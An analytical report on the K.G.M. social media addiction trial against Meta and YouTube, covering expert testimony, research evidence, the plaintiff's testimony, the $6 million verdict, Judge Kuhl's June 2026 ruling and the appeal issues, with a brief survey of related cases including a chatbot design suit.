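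Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist and one of the experts, said that a certain type of video may draw people to YouTube, but "very quickly the medium will overtake the significance of the content itself". Another expert, the neuroscientist Eva Telzer, called social media addiction "content agnostic". These opinions fit the plaintiffs' theory well, but they rest more on clinical experience and knowledge of how habits form than on experiments that changed a feature. The companies found a 2019 editorial by a third expert, the pediatrician Dimitri Christakis, which stated that "content drives any observed effects". Kuhl did not think this one sentence contradicted Christakis's view that features also cause harm.

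She was still justified in letting the experts testify, because they met the low standard set in *Garner*. But she ruled only that a jury could reasonably hear their opinions, not that researchers had isolated the effect of design.

### What the research found

Researchers dispute how strongly social media is linked to poor mental health, partly because they measure different things. A much-cited 2019 paper by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found a correlation of −0.056 between the hours adolescents spent on social media and their well-being, on a scale where zero means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Hours of use would account for about 0.3 percent of the differences in well-being. Orben and Przybylski argued that the effect was too small to matter. Twenge replied that the result pointed in the same direction as many other studies, and that most of the paper was about screen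 time in general, including television.

Social media could seriously harm a few people even if its average effect is small. If it made one teenager in 50 very ill and did nothing to the rest, a survey of all of them would find only a weak correlation. This matters because K.G.M. did not need to show that Instagram harms the typical user.

Christakis cited a larger figure from a federal survey of US high school students. Frequent users of social media had a 35 percent higher risk of persistent sadness, a 21 percent higher risk of seriously considering suicide and a 16 percent higher risk of making a suicide plan. If 30 in every 100 infrequent users were persistently sad, about 40 in every 100 frequent users would be. But the survey covered each student only once, so it could not show which came first. Christakis acknowledged that one could credibly argue that sadness leads to social media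 use, but thought it more likely that each contributes to the other.

Studies that follow the same children over time deal with this problem better. The largest is the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, which began scanning the brains of nearly 12,000 American children in 2016, when they were 9 or 10. Bagot is one of its investigators. *Social Media Is Changing Children's Brains, Expert Testifies in Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) describes a paper that used the study's data and was published two days after the trial began. Children with "problematic" social media use had higher odds of later depressive symptoms, suicidal behavior, disturbed sleep and drug or alcohol use.

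The order of events in that paper supports the plaintiffs, but its measure of problematic use overlaps with poor mental health. Bagot's report lists depression or stress when social media is unavailable, and harm to health or schoolwork, among the signs of problematic use. A child who is already struggling is therefore more likely to count as a problematic user. Measuring use first and mental health later reduces this overlap but doesn't remove it.

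Experiments avoid the question of which came first, social media use or low well-being. Twenge relied on studies that randomly assigned people to give up or cut back on social media. In those studies, people who did so for two weeks or more became less lonely and less depressed. This is the best evidence in the ruling that social media use itself can lower well-being. But the participants knew which group they were in and may have expected to feel better. And people who give up Instagram lose both its posts and its features, so the studies cannot show which of them caused the harm.

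A few studies came closer to testing a feature. Telzer's team scanned adolescents' brains while they waited for positive, negative or neutral social feedback, and found that those who habitually checked social media became more sensitive to such feedback over the years. But the team measured brain activity, not illness, and Telzer told a newspaper at the time that "we can't make causal claims" from the study about changes in the brain. On filters, Drew Cingel, a communication researcher, cited work linking poorer body image to editing one's own photographs, and a study in which people felt worse about their bodies immediately after seeing other people's edited pictures. The second finding is stronger evidence of causation, but the first fits K.G.M.'s design theory better because she can trace it to a tool the company supplied rather than to something another user posted.

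Researchers outside the litigation have been more cautious than the plaintiffs' experts. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. Telzer herself and four co-authors wrote in a 2025 paper that the associations between social media and adolescent well-being were "inconclusive". Kuhl noted that the five may not have considered everything Telzer reviewed for the litigation, and left the companies free to raise the paper at trial.

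### K.G.M.'s own account

No study could establish what had happened to K.G.M., so the case depended heavily on her own testimony. At a hearing in October 2025, Simonsen, a lawyer for the companies, argued that only an expert can identify the medical cause of an injury. According to Bloomberg's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025), Kuhl asked what would distinguish a distressed person who sees a doctor from one who does not. The jury eventually heard from both K.G.M. and experts.

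She testified on February 26, 2026. The details below come from *20-year-old claiming social media addiction in landmark trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) and the Oregon television station KTVZ.

| Feature | What K.G.M. described | How well this separates design from content |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay | She would decide to stop after one YouTube video, "but then it would autoplay and I would be on for hours" | Well, because the next video started whatever it was about |
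| Beauty filters | "Almost all" of the Instagram photographs her lawyers displayed, on a canvas banner nearly 35 feet long, had one | Well, because Instagram supplied the tool and she used it on her own face |
| Notifications | They gave her a "rush", and she left class to check them in the bathroom, a habit she still has | Partly, because the platforms sent the alerts but other people's responses made them exciting |
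| Likes | She opened extra accounts to like her own posts, and used a service that traded likes | Poorly, because she wanted approval from other users |

The plaintiff's testimony about autoplay is probably the clearest evidence that a feature changed her behavior. She testified that she had decided to stop watching but stayed when the software played another video. This is still one person's memory of her childhood, and it explains her lost hours better than her depression, so the jury needed expert testimony to connect the two.

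Filters could be linked more directly to an injury. K.G.M. said she had not had the feelings associated with her body dysmorphia before she began using social media and filters. The jury saw a childhood video in which she celebrated passing 100 YouTube subscribers and then apologized for her "ugly appearance". The timing fits her account but doesn't rule out other explanations, because she was only 9 when she joined Instagram and many girls start to worry about their looks in the years after that. Meta's lawyer also told jurors that her health records mentioned body image issues among the difficulties of her childhood, as The Republic reported.

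The plaintiff had uploaded 200 videos to YouTube by age 10 and opened nearly two dozen accounts across YouTube and Instagram. According to a Bloomberg headline, she scrolled for 16 hours in a single day. She also scrolled at school, where teachers sometimes reprimanded her. Hours alone can't show whether she felt a compulsion or had a strong interest in the posts, but 16 hours in a day is hard to explain as ordinary enjoyment.

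K.G.M. testified that users bullied her on YouTube and that she stayed because the thought of leaving "bothered me more than the comments". Her reluctance to leave is evidence of compulsion, which the jury could consider. The hurt from the comments is harm from content, for which it could not award damages. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that Kuhl, who later found substantial evidence that the features had harmed K.G.M., noted that the jury was repeatedly told not to consider content. That instruction protects the companies only if jurors use it to subtract the harm that posts caused. A juror who simply ignored the posts might have blamed the features for all of the harm.

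### Bagot's diagnosis and the word "addiction"

Bagot connected the general research to K.G.M. over four days of testimony. She called K.G.M.'s behavior "very classically addiction" because K.G.M. kept returning to platforms that were hurting her. She believed YouTube came first, and compared it to a machete that "cleared the path" through a jungle for other addictions.

The machete comparison mattered to the case against YouTube because it could make the company responsible for part of the harm K.G.M. suffered on other apps. It is also one of the hardest claims to test, because a child who likes one app is likely to try others, and nobody can observe what K.G.M. would have done on Instagram if she had never seen YouTube.

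The companies replied that social media addiction is not a recognized illness. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's standard guide, does not list it, and neither does the *International Classification of Diseases*. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, testified that he does not believe Instagram addiction exists. The psychiatrist Satel (2026) also warned in *Can You Really Be ‘Addicted’ to Social Media?* that the science of addiction is more complicated than the companies' opponents suggest.

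Lembke answered that the manual does not use the word "addiction" for drugs either. It uses the term "use disorders," which clinicians diagnose from a pattern of behavior because no brain scan or blood test can diagnose them. She summarizes the pattern as loss of control, compulsion, craving and continued use despite the consequences. The companies said this would turn almost any pleasure into an addiction, and at her deposition a lawyer described a man who runs every other day and gets irritable when work makes him miss a run. Lembke said she would not call him addicted, because he had shown no compulsion and irritability alone is not enough.

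Her definition is reasonable, but Bagot used the word more loosely, treating "addiction", "overuse", "problematic use" and "compulsive use" as equivalent. This makes her testimony that 25 to 30 percent of the children in the brain study are addicted hard to interpret. A parent might agree that a quarter of teenagers use their phones too much without thinking that a quarter have a disorder comparable to alcoholism. Lembke said that about 40 percent of patients at Stanford's adolescent recovery clinic now come with social media addiction, according to California Insider's *Defense Pushes Back on Plaintiff’s Addiction Narrative in Landmark Social Media Trial*. That is evidence that some young people need treatment, but it doesn't show how common the problem is outside the clinic.

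Psychiatrists on both sides had reservations about the word "addiction." Meta's lawyer Paul Schmidt said that Bagot had never diagnosed any of her own adolescent patients with social media addiction, Luciano-Adams reported. Bagot replied that the term tends to be stigmatizing, so she typically doesn't tell young patients that they have an addiction. Krishna, a psychiatrist who testified for the defense, gave the same reason for not using it, according to California Insider's *Genetics, Family History Behind Plaintiff’s Mental Health Struggles, Not Social Media*.

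The questions on the verdict form were about negligence and harm, so the jury did not have to decide whether K.G.M.'s use of the platforms counted as an addiction. She could have won by proving that the features kept her awake and worsened her anxiety. But she still needed evidence that she found it hard to stop. Without it, her long hours on the platforms would have looked like a choice to watch things she enjoyed, which is close to the companies' argument that the content was responsible.

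### Internal records and the executives

Company documents could support K.G.M.'s case by showing what the companies knew, which matters for negligence, and by helping to show that the features can cause harm. Kuhl let the experts use the documents as evidence of causation, reasoning that anyone studying a drug's side effects would want to see the manufacturer's records.

At trial, K.G.M.'s lawyers confronted Meta executives with internal records showing that they had kept beauty filters despite staff concerns that the filters could harm young people. The records were strong evidence of carelessness because they showed a decision to accept a specific risk from a specific feature. They were weaker evidence of causation, since staff concerns don't establish that the filters caused harm, and those concerns might have been about the edited pictures that other users would see.

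Some of the companies' own research had the same limitation. Ramin Mojtabai, another of the plaintiffs' experts, cited an internal Instagram survey in which 10 percent of adolescents reported comparing themselves unfavorably with others on YouTube. The figure suggests that YouTube is not as harmless as a television set, but it is little evidence about autoplay, because people compare themselves with what they see in the videos.

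Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified for a full day on February 18. Lanier, K.G.M.'s lead lawyer, questioned him about addiction and about children under 13, Instagram's minimum age. According to ABA Journal's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg testifies in first social media addiction trial* (2026), Zuckerberg denied that Instagram manipulates these children. He also said that Meta had discussed products for children but never launched any. Mosseri and Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice president of engineering, also denied designing their platforms to addict people.

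These denials were mostly about intent. A feature can be habit-forming even if its designers only wanted people to enjoy it, so the executives' testimony did little to rebut the evidence of causation. It had more bearing on whether jurors believed the companies had taken the danger seriously.

### Family conflict and the treatment records

Meta argued that K.G.M. had suffered a great deal but that Instagram was not the reason. Her health records described verbal and physical abuse. In cross-examination, Meta's lawyer Phyllis Jones played videos K.G.M. had taken of her mother yelling at her. K.G.M. agreed that her mother had been physically and emotionally abusive around sixth grade, when K.G.M. was harming herself. Earlier that day, K.G.M. had said she would not now call her mother's behavior abuse.

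Jones also pointed K.G.M. to her 2025 deposition nearly 20 times when it contradicted her testimony. Many of the contradictions concerned her family. At trial she said that particular events had not affected her mental health or had not contributed much, but a year earlier she had often said the opposite. She replied that she "may have misspoke at times". The contradictions made her a less credible witness about her family, the most important alternative cause of her problems. But a difficult home and a harmful app can both harm a child's mental health, so the contradictions did not rule out harm from the platforms.

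Testimony from people who had known or treated K.G.M. also supported Meta. A high school counselor said that K.G.M. often talked about being stressed by her mother and wanted to attend a college with a dormitory so she could leave home. In a recorded deposition, a psychiatrist who had treated her years earlier attributed her troubles primarily to "significant" family conflict, according to the Daily Journal's *Social media addiction trial nears close as psychiatrist cites family conflict* (2026). The psychiatrist's testimony is some of the defense's best evidence because it reflects a view formed during treatment rather than for a lawsuit. It doesn't rule out a contributing cause, though, since the psychiatrist described family conflict as the primary cause, not the only one.

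Victoria Burke, a therapist who saw K.G.M. for about six months in 2019, was more helpful to the plaintiff. She testified that K.G.M.'s social media and sense of self "were closely related", and that events online could "make or break her mood". But Meta's lawyer spent about three hours on Burke's notes, which focused on bullying at school and trouble at home. They mentioned social media mostly as a place where K.G.M. felt seen when she did not feel she belonged anywhere else.

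The companies argued from evidence like this that the platforms were a way of coping with distress. K.G.M.'s lawyers answered that her distress made her an easier target. Both can be true, since someone who starts drinking to cope with a bad marriage may still become an alcoholic, and the drinking may then make their other problems worse. Kuhl made a similar point before trial, when ByteDance argued that K.G.M.'s problems began before she used TikTok. The Los Angeles Superior Court order of November 2025 left the jury to decide whether later use had added to them.

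No doctor or therapist had ever diagnosed K.G.M. with a social media addiction or told her to use Instagram less. She said she had never raised the subject because she expected them to tell her to quit, which she didn't want to do. A person with a compulsion might behave that way, but it also means her records contain little independent evidence of one. Bagot thought the records showed signs of addiction even though they didn't name it. Schmidt pointed out that Bagot was the only doctor to read them that way, and that she had spent only a few hours with K.G.M. Krishna, who concluded that the anxiety predated social media, had interviewed K.G.M. for three hours and reviewed more than 200 medical records.

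Bagot weakened her position by claiming too much. Asked about family, friends and school, she said, "I don't consider those contributing" to the addiction. A jury might have found that hard to accept given the records. She was more persuasive when she added that these stresses and social media use had made each other worse over time, which was all K.G.M. needed to show.

### YouTube's separate defense

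YouTube's lawyer said in his opening statement that "it's not social media and it's not an addiction" (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Google lawyer on YouTube*). The company compared itself to television and presented data showing that K.G.M. had spent an average of half an hour a day on YouTube in recent years. She had averaged about one minute a day on YouTube Shorts, the feed of short vertical videos with infinite scroll, since Shorts launched in 2020.

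The figure for Shorts, one minute a day, is strong evidence against any claim that infinite scroll on YouTube harmed her. The half-hour average is weaker evidence, because her lawyers' account of YouTube was mainly about her childhood. She started watching at 6, to see people play the children's video game *Animal Jam*, and was already in her mid-teens when Shorts appeared. An average can also hide long sessions on a few days. Given YouTube's own numbers, the main basis for blaming its design is therefore autoplay and notifications in earlier years.

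That made the distinction between a feature and a video especially important. Bagot had conceded before trial that people sometimes use YouTube in ways unlike social media, so Kuhl concluded that a plaintiff would have to trace her injuries to YouTube's social media features and not just to watching videos. The plaintiff's testimony about autoplay provided some of that link. Her interest in *Animal Jam* supports the companies' view that content drew her in, but it doesn't explain why she stayed after deciding to leave.

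Both companies also pointed to tools that let users and parents monitor and limit use. If those tools worked and a family ignored them, the link between the design and the harm would be weaker. K.G.M. said that whenever she tried to limit herself, "it wouldn't work and I just couldn't get off". Béjar tested Instagram's safety features after leaving Meta in 2021 and judged them ineffective, though he did not measure anyone's mental health. The evidence about notifications supports each side a little. K.G.M. found the setting and turned them off, then turned them on again because she wanted to see "who was liking my video".

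## The jury's findings, the damages and the appeal

The jurors heard about bullying comments and family conflict as well as autoplay and beauty filters, but Kuhl's instructions limited which of these could make Meta and YouTube liable. According to the passages AEI quotes, jurors could hold a company responsible only if the harm came from a "feature or activity" of the platform's design or operation, and not just because the company displayed other people's posts or recommended them to K.G.M.

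Newsday (2026) described this as an instruction to disregard content, but the wording AEI quotes is narrower. It barred jurors from holding a company liable for carrying or recommending a post, but let them consider how the posts had affected K.G.M. Kuhl had said in her November 2025 order (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025) that Meta "certainly may argue to the jury" that content had caused the injuries. Jurors could therefore use content to clear a company but not to blame it.

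### The verdict forms and the votes

The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) has the same seven questions as the form for Meta, two on negligence and five on failure to warn. The jury answered yes to all seven for both companies.

Jurors were asked whether each company knew or should have known that its platform could be dangerous to minors. Their yes answers therefore don't establish that either company actually knew, though some press accounts suggest they do. Newsday, for example, reported that the jury found each company "knew."

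A civil verdict in California needs the votes of nine of the 12 jurors. Ten sided with K.G.M. on every question about negligence and warnings, and the same two disagreed each time (Schulze and Leib, 2026, *Jury decides YouTube, Meta should pay $6 million in damages*). The vote on compensatory damages and on each company's share was 9–3, according to the Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026), so one more dissenter on damages would have prevented an award.

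The jurors received the case on March 13 and deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. They asked about Instagram's features and YouTube data (MLex, *Jury in Calif. social media trial asks about Instagram features, YouTube data*). They also told Kuhl that they had "difficulty coming to a consensus regarding one defendant", TPI Media Group reported, without naming the company. Their questions suggest that they seriously considered the features rather than voting on whether they liked social media.

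### How the damages add up

The jury set compensatory damages at $3 million and found Meta responsible for 70 percent of the harm and YouTube for 30 percent. Later the same day, it added $3 million in punitive damages.

| | Meta | YouTube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responsibility | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Compensatory damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
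| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

The punitive damages did not have to follow the 70/30 split. Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, so a California jury considers how bad each company's conduct was and how much money it has. Before the jury decided on them, Lanier held up a jar of M&Ms and said that each one stood for $1 billion of the companies' worth, which is more than 100 times the total award of $6 million.

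A juror told reporters that some of the panel had wanted a higher figure, but they worried about giving one young woman so much money at once. "We wanted them to feel it," she said of the companies, according to Newsday. The jurors' caution makes the award easier to defend, because the punitive damages are equal to the compensatory damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional.

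The division of responsibility is more open to challenge. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* lists only Meta and YouTube, whose percentages had to add up to 100. It omits TikTok and Snap, which had settled, and K.G.M.'s mother, who K.G.M. agreed at trial was abusive around the time K.G.M. was in sixth grade. In California, each defendant pays only its own share of damages for emotional suffering and similar harm, so adding another name can reduce what Meta and YouTube owe.

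In April 2026, the California Court of Appeal dealt with a similar omission in *Doe v. Coronado Unified School District*. The court upheld the finding that the school district had been negligent and the amount of the damages. But it held that the trial judge should have let jurors assign part of the fault to the plaintiff's parents, and it ordered a limited retrial. Meta and YouTube could use this decision if they asked Kuhl to list someone else and had evidence that the person or company was at fault. If they succeeded, they might pay less, but the findings of negligence would remain.

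### What malice means in California

To award punitive damages, the jury had to find that a company had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". K.G.M. had to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, meaning it was highly probable. For her other claims, she only had to show that they were more likely true than not.

Section 3294 of California's Civil Code defines malice as intending to injure someone or engaging in "despicable" conduct with a willful and conscious disregard for other people's rights or safety. K.G.M. therefore did not have to prove that anyone at Meta wanted to hurt children, but proving carelessness was not enough. A company that never studies whether its notifications disturb children's sleep may be negligent. To act with malice, it would have to know that the notifications were probably doing serious harm and deliberately keep sending them.

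When a corporation is the defendant, the plaintiff must also connect this state of mind to an officer, director or managing agent who took part in the conduct, authorized it or approved it afterward. The executives' testimony therefore mattered more for punitive damages than for causation. The juror who spoke to reporters said that Zuckerberg had "changed it back and forth", which did not "sit well" with the jury.

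*Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the jury found the companies "malicious, fraudulent, and oppressive". The verdict form combines malice, fraud and oppression in one question, so a yes means only that the jury found at least one of them. It doesn't show whether the jurors thought either company had deceived K.G.M.

### The ruling of June 9, 2026

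Both companies then asked Kuhl for judgment notwithstanding the verdict or a new trial, and she denied both requests in a 26-page ruling. When considering judgment notwithstanding the verdict, she had to draw every fair inference from the evidence in K.G.M.'s favor. When considering a new trial, she could weigh the evidence herself and disbelieve witnesses, but she could grant one for weak evidence only if the jury clearly should have reached a different verdict.

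**Section 230.** Meta argued that K.G.M. was addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. It said that its features merely helped to publish content such as messages, likes and photos, according to Hollingsworth LLP's *The 2026 Social Media Verdicts and What They Mean for Tech Companies* (2026). Kuhl answered that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices. She also found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", Insurance Journal reported.

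That finding answers the legal objection only if Section 230 depends on what caused the harm, as Kuhl has held since 2023.

Meta relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* to argue that the First Amendment protects the arranging of posts as expression. Kuhl noted that she had rejected the companies' constitutional arguments before. She wrote that there was substantial evidence of YouTube features that would "maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction", whatever a video expressed (quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). Her legal reasoning was largely the same as before, but she now applied the distinction between features and content to trial evidence rather than to allegations and pretrial testimony.

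On causation, Kuhl held that the evidence was enough for jurors to find Instagram's features a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s harms. MediaPost quotes her describing those harms as "including social media addiction". This wording helps the plaintiff because compulsive use is the injury she can most easily trace to a feature. If compulsive use is a harm in itself, the companies cannot defeat her whole case by showing that her depression came from her home life. They could still argue that $3 million is too much for compulsive use alone.

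**Warnings.** Kuhl also upheld the failure-to-warn verdict, finding that Meta had never adequately warned minors about its features.

**Punitive damages.** Kuhl wrote that Meta had operated Instagram with "a willful and conscious disregard" for its minor users' rights and safety, wording that closely follows the statutory definition of malice. The passage about YouTube that the Social Media Victims Law Center quotes is milder, referring to evidence "suggesting that YouTube prioritized its own profits" over minors' safety. Many negligent businesses do the same, and it amounts to malice only if senior people knew how serious the danger was and went ahead anyway. YouTube therefore has a better chance than Meta of overturning its share of the punitive damages.

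### What the appeals court can change

Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July 2026. Their lawyers were to set out their arguments in later filings, ABC News reported. The appeal, still at an early stage, goes to the California Court of Appeal, where three justices will read the trial record and the briefs without hearing witnesses again. The losing side can then ask the California Supreme Court to take the case, and after that the US Supreme Court, which could consider only the federal questions.

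Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates* points out that the companies can also challenge the rulings that sent the case to trial. Goldman, the law professor, told the outlet it was possible that "these trials get entirely vaporized". That could happen if the justices decided that Section 230 bars every theory K.G.M. relied on, because she would then have no claim left to retry.

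How closely the justices examine a ruling depends on what kind of question it settled.

| Issue on appeal | How the Court of Appeal reviews it |
|---|---|
| Whether Section 230 or the First Amendment protects a feature | It decides afresh, without deferring to Kuhl |
| Whether the companies owed K.G.M. a duty of care | It decides afresh |
| Whether the jury instructions stated the law correctly | It decides afresh |
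| Whether the companies were careless, and whether that harmed K.G.M. | It upholds the jury if substantial evidence supports the finding |
| Whether a company acted with malice | It looks for substantial evidence that malice was highly probable |
| Whether Kuhl should have excluded certain evidence | It usually defers to her unless her decision was unreasonable |

The substantial evidence standard favors the side that won at trial, because the justices do not decide which witnesses they would have believed. A psychiatrist who had treated K.G.M. blamed family conflict, while Bagot blamed the platforms. The jurors could prefer Bagot's opinion as long as it had a reasonable basis. Meta's spokesperson acknowledged to MediaPost that "the bar for overturning a jury verdict is very high".

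That bar is much lower for questions of law. The justices could accept everything K.G.M. said about staying up to watch videos and still hold that Section 230 protects autoplay. The companies therefore have good reason to concentrate on the federal defenses. Appeals courts also often re-examine the crucial facts in free speech cases, so the companies could dispute again whether a feature worked regardless of content.

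Meta and YouTube may also object to some of the evidence the jury heard. An expert interviewed by the Harvard Gazette (2026) expected them to do so and to rely on Section 230. At the June hearing, they argued that the jury had heard content-related evidence that federal law prohibited, according to Legaltech News' *Meta, YouTube Move to Toss $6M Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

This argument is probably harder to win than the one about Section 230's meaning. Jurors had to learn something about the hurtful comments to understand why it mattered that K.G.M. stayed on YouTube despite them. Meta was also free to blame content, so Kuhl could hardly have kept the subject out of the trial. To get a new trial in California, the companies would also have to show a reasonable chance that they would have done better without the error. The votes may help them, because courts sometimes treat a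 close vote as a sign that an error mattered, and two more dissenters would have prevented a verdict on liability.

### Can jurors leave the posts out?

Kuhl's June ruling relies partly on jurors having been told repeatedly not to consider content. California courts presume that jurors follow their instructions. This is sensible, since the evidence in most trials doesn't all point to one permissible conclusion. But the presumption helps K.G.M. only if jurors who followed the instructions would have reached a verdict based on design.

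Her testimony about autoplay fits easily within the instruction, because the software started another video after she had decided to stop. Likes are harder to classify because another user supplies the like, while Instagram counts it and displays the total. Judges disagree about whether this is third-party content or a feature of the platform's design, and conscientious jurors could too.

Infinite scroll raises a different problem because it can also harm a girl by showing her more hurtful posts. A juror could agree that Meta was not liable for carrying or recommending those posts, but still blame the feed for making it so hard to stop looking at them. That seems consistent with the instruction AEI quotes. The damages would still include harm caused by content, and it is doubtful that Section 230 allows this.

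The damages form made it difficult to separate out harm caused by content. Its first question, "What are K.G.M.'s damages?", had space for one number and did not mention features. A juror who thought that bullying or other people's posts had caused half of K.G.M.'s distress had nowhere to record this. The percentages could not reflect it either, because jurors had to divide all the responsibility between Meta and YouTube. The juror would have had to subtract that harm mentally before agreeing on a figure. The instructions may have led all nine jurors in the majority on damages to do so, but nobody can check whether they did.

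The verdict establishes that ten jurors thought each company's carelessness in designing or operating its platform had contributed to K.G.M.'s harm. AEI's commentary describes it as "the jury's finding" that third-party content was not what harmed K.G.M., but the jury made no such finding. Under the substantial factor test, jurors who believed that posts had done most of the damage would still have had to answer yes on causation if they thought the platforms' design had contributed a smaller but still significant part.

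A clearer instruction could have reduced the problem. Kuhl might have told jurors that they could award damages for lost sleep or compulsive use caused by an endless feed, but not for distress at what the feed contained. That would have fitted her 2023 reasoning well. But jurors would then have had to separate the causes of a mental illness, which psychiatrists could not do in court, and perhaps no instruction could make that possible.

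### Which feature did the harm?

The first question on each form covers the whole "design or operation" of a platform. One juror might have blamed infinite scroll, another beauty filters and a third Meta's failure to keep young children off Instagram. The forms did not require jurors to agree on what was at fault, and their answers do not identify a feature.

If the appeals court decided that federal law protects some features but not others, K.G.M. would argue that the unprotected features are enough to support the verdict, while the companies would argue that the jurors may have based it on the protected ones.

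California law gives K.G.M. a good starting point on appeal. In *Tavaglione v. Billings* (1993), the state's Supreme Court said that an appeals court should uphold a general verdict if at least one of the issues behind it is supported by substantial evidence and unaffected by error. A general verdict states only which side wins, while in a special verdict jurors answer questions of fact and the judge works out the result. Advocate's *An appellate perspective on verdict forms* explains that a form's content determines which kind it is, whatever its title.

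K.G.M.'s verdict forms look like special verdicts because they take the jury through each claim step by step, which could weaken her reliance on *Tavaglione*. GMSR's *Appellate Insights*, a guide from an appellate law firm, warns that courts cannot supply missing findings to save a special verdict. But the jurors decided every element of negligence that was theirs to decide, including carelessness, causation and damages. California law does not make identifying the responsible feature a separate element. If the companies wanted the jury to identify one, they needed to request that question before deliberations began.

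The justices would not automatically order a new trial even if they found that Kuhl had let the jury consider a forbidden theory. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a case about a car's design, California's Supreme Court held that an appeals court must ask whether a faulty instruction probably affected the verdict. It should look at the evidence, the other instructions, the lawyers' arguments and any sign that the error misled the jury. So if K.G.M.'s lawyers spent most of their closing arguments on infinite scroll and filters, a mistake about age checks might not lead to a new trial.

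The companies have a stronger argument if the First Amendment protects one of the features. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), white merchants in Mississippi had won damages over a civil rights boycott that was mostly peaceful but involved some violence. The US Supreme Court held that they could recover only the losses caused by unlawful conduct. By the same reasoning, K.G.M. could not keep damages for harm caused by a feature that counts as protected speech. Her $3 million award is a single sum, so the justices could not subtract those damages and might order a new trial.

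The jurors cannot supply the missing detail now, because California's evidence rules do not let either side attack a verdict with testimony about how jurors reasoned. If a juror told a reporter that autoplay had decided the case, the appeals court could not rely on that statement.

A more detailed verdict form would have avoided some of this uncertainty. The R Street Institute argues that a plaintiff should have to identify one design choice and show that it created a foreseeable risk, that the company could reasonably have guarded against that risk, and that its failure to do so injured her. Jurors could have decided those points for each feature, and an appeals court could then have discarded the findings on any feature that federal law protects. Meta and YouTube would also have had a better idea of what to change.

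But a longer verdict form would have made the jury's work harder, and perhaps less accurate. K.G.M. described notifications that brought her back, autoplay that kept her there and filters that changed how she saw herself. Jurors might reasonably think that these features together had harmed her, without being sure that any one would have been enough. Longer forms also make contradictory answers more likely, and according to GMSR's guide, a special verdict with irreconcilable findings requires a new trial.

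The uncertainty is worse for YouTube than for Meta. Instagram's beauty filters are the feature least likely to be protected by Section 230, and the evidence about them was some of the strongest at trial. K.G.M.'s case against YouTube depended mainly on autoplay and notifications. If the appeals court held that Section 230 protects both, little of the negligent design claim against YouTube would remain, whatever the jurors' reasoning.

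Without the design claim, K.G.M. would still have her failure-to-warn claim. The jury could award damages if it found for her on either claim, and the form does not divide the $3 million between them, so her lawyers can argue that the full amount stands. But the failure-to-warn claim has the same weakness as the design claim, because no question on the form identifies which danger the missing warning should have described. The companies could therefore say that the warning concerned other people's posts.

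## The same theory in other courts and against AI chatbots

By early November 2026, no second jury in the California coordinated proceeding had reached a verdict, because the plaintiffs in the next four test cases had settled or withdrawn. Another trial with a more detailed verdict form might have shown which features jurors blame. States and a school district also sued over the platforms' design, but some relied on different laws and so had to prove different things. Families of chatbot users have brought similar claims about software that generates its own messages.

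| Case | Legal claim | Conduct attacked | Section 230 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four young people, California state court | Negligence | Features such as autoplay and infinite scroll | Kuhl's earlier rulings applied | Settlements and withdrawals |
| New Mexico v. Meta | Consumer protection | Harming children's mental health and concealing sexual exploitation | The judge refused to dismiss the case in 2024 | $375 million penalty, then $567 million and ordered changes |
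| 29 states v. Meta, federal court | Deception, unfair practices and children's privacy | Denials of addictiveness, a few features and data collection | Limited the unfairness claims to three kinds of feature | Settlement during trial |
| Breathitt County schools, federal court | Negligence and public nuisance | Design that allegedly burdened schools | Limited the claims feature by feature | Settlements before trial |
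| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, federal court | Product liability, negligence and others | A chatbot app's design | Not raised in the motion to dismiss | Most claims proceeded, then a settlement |

### Four test cases without a verdict

R.K.C., the Florida teenager who had asked Kuhl to allow a strict liability claim, was due to go to trial on July 27. He said compulsive social media use had contributed to his anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts. YouTube settled with him in June, and TikTok and Snap followed in July. He dropped his claims against Meta on July 22, according to The Straits Times' *US teenager drops suit against Meta in social media addiction case* (2026), so no jury will hear his strict liability claim.

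Meta said that it had paid the plaintiff nothing and that his claims "never held up". His lawyers said he wanted to avoid a grueling trial and focus on his recovery. His withdrawal is weak evidence for or against his claims, because a plaintiff with three settlements has less to gain from weeks in court, and K.G.M.'s cross-examination had shown how painful a trial could be.

In August, Kuhl denied Meta's request for judgment on negligence claims, according to MLex's *Meta denied judgment against claims in California social media addiction case* (2026). She found that experts had offered evidence that Meta's platforms can and do cause the alleged harms, and that a jury could blame Meta's features rather than a third party. MLex's summary names no plaintiff, but the ruling came four weeks after R.K.C.'s case ended, so it probably concerned one or more of the three cases then scheduled for October.

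One of those three soon ended too, when P.M-Y., a 15-year-old from New Jersey, dropped her claims against Meta, Google and Snap on August 20. The companies said they had paid her nothing, although TikTok had settled earlier. In Claims Journal's *Teen Drops Lawsuit Against Meta, Google and Snap Ahead of Trial* (2026), Meta said that her mental health condition predated her social media use and that many of the other cases "fit the same pattern". Jurors had rejected a similar defense in K.G.M.'s case, but it could succeed against a plaintiff whose health did not get worse after she joined the platforms.

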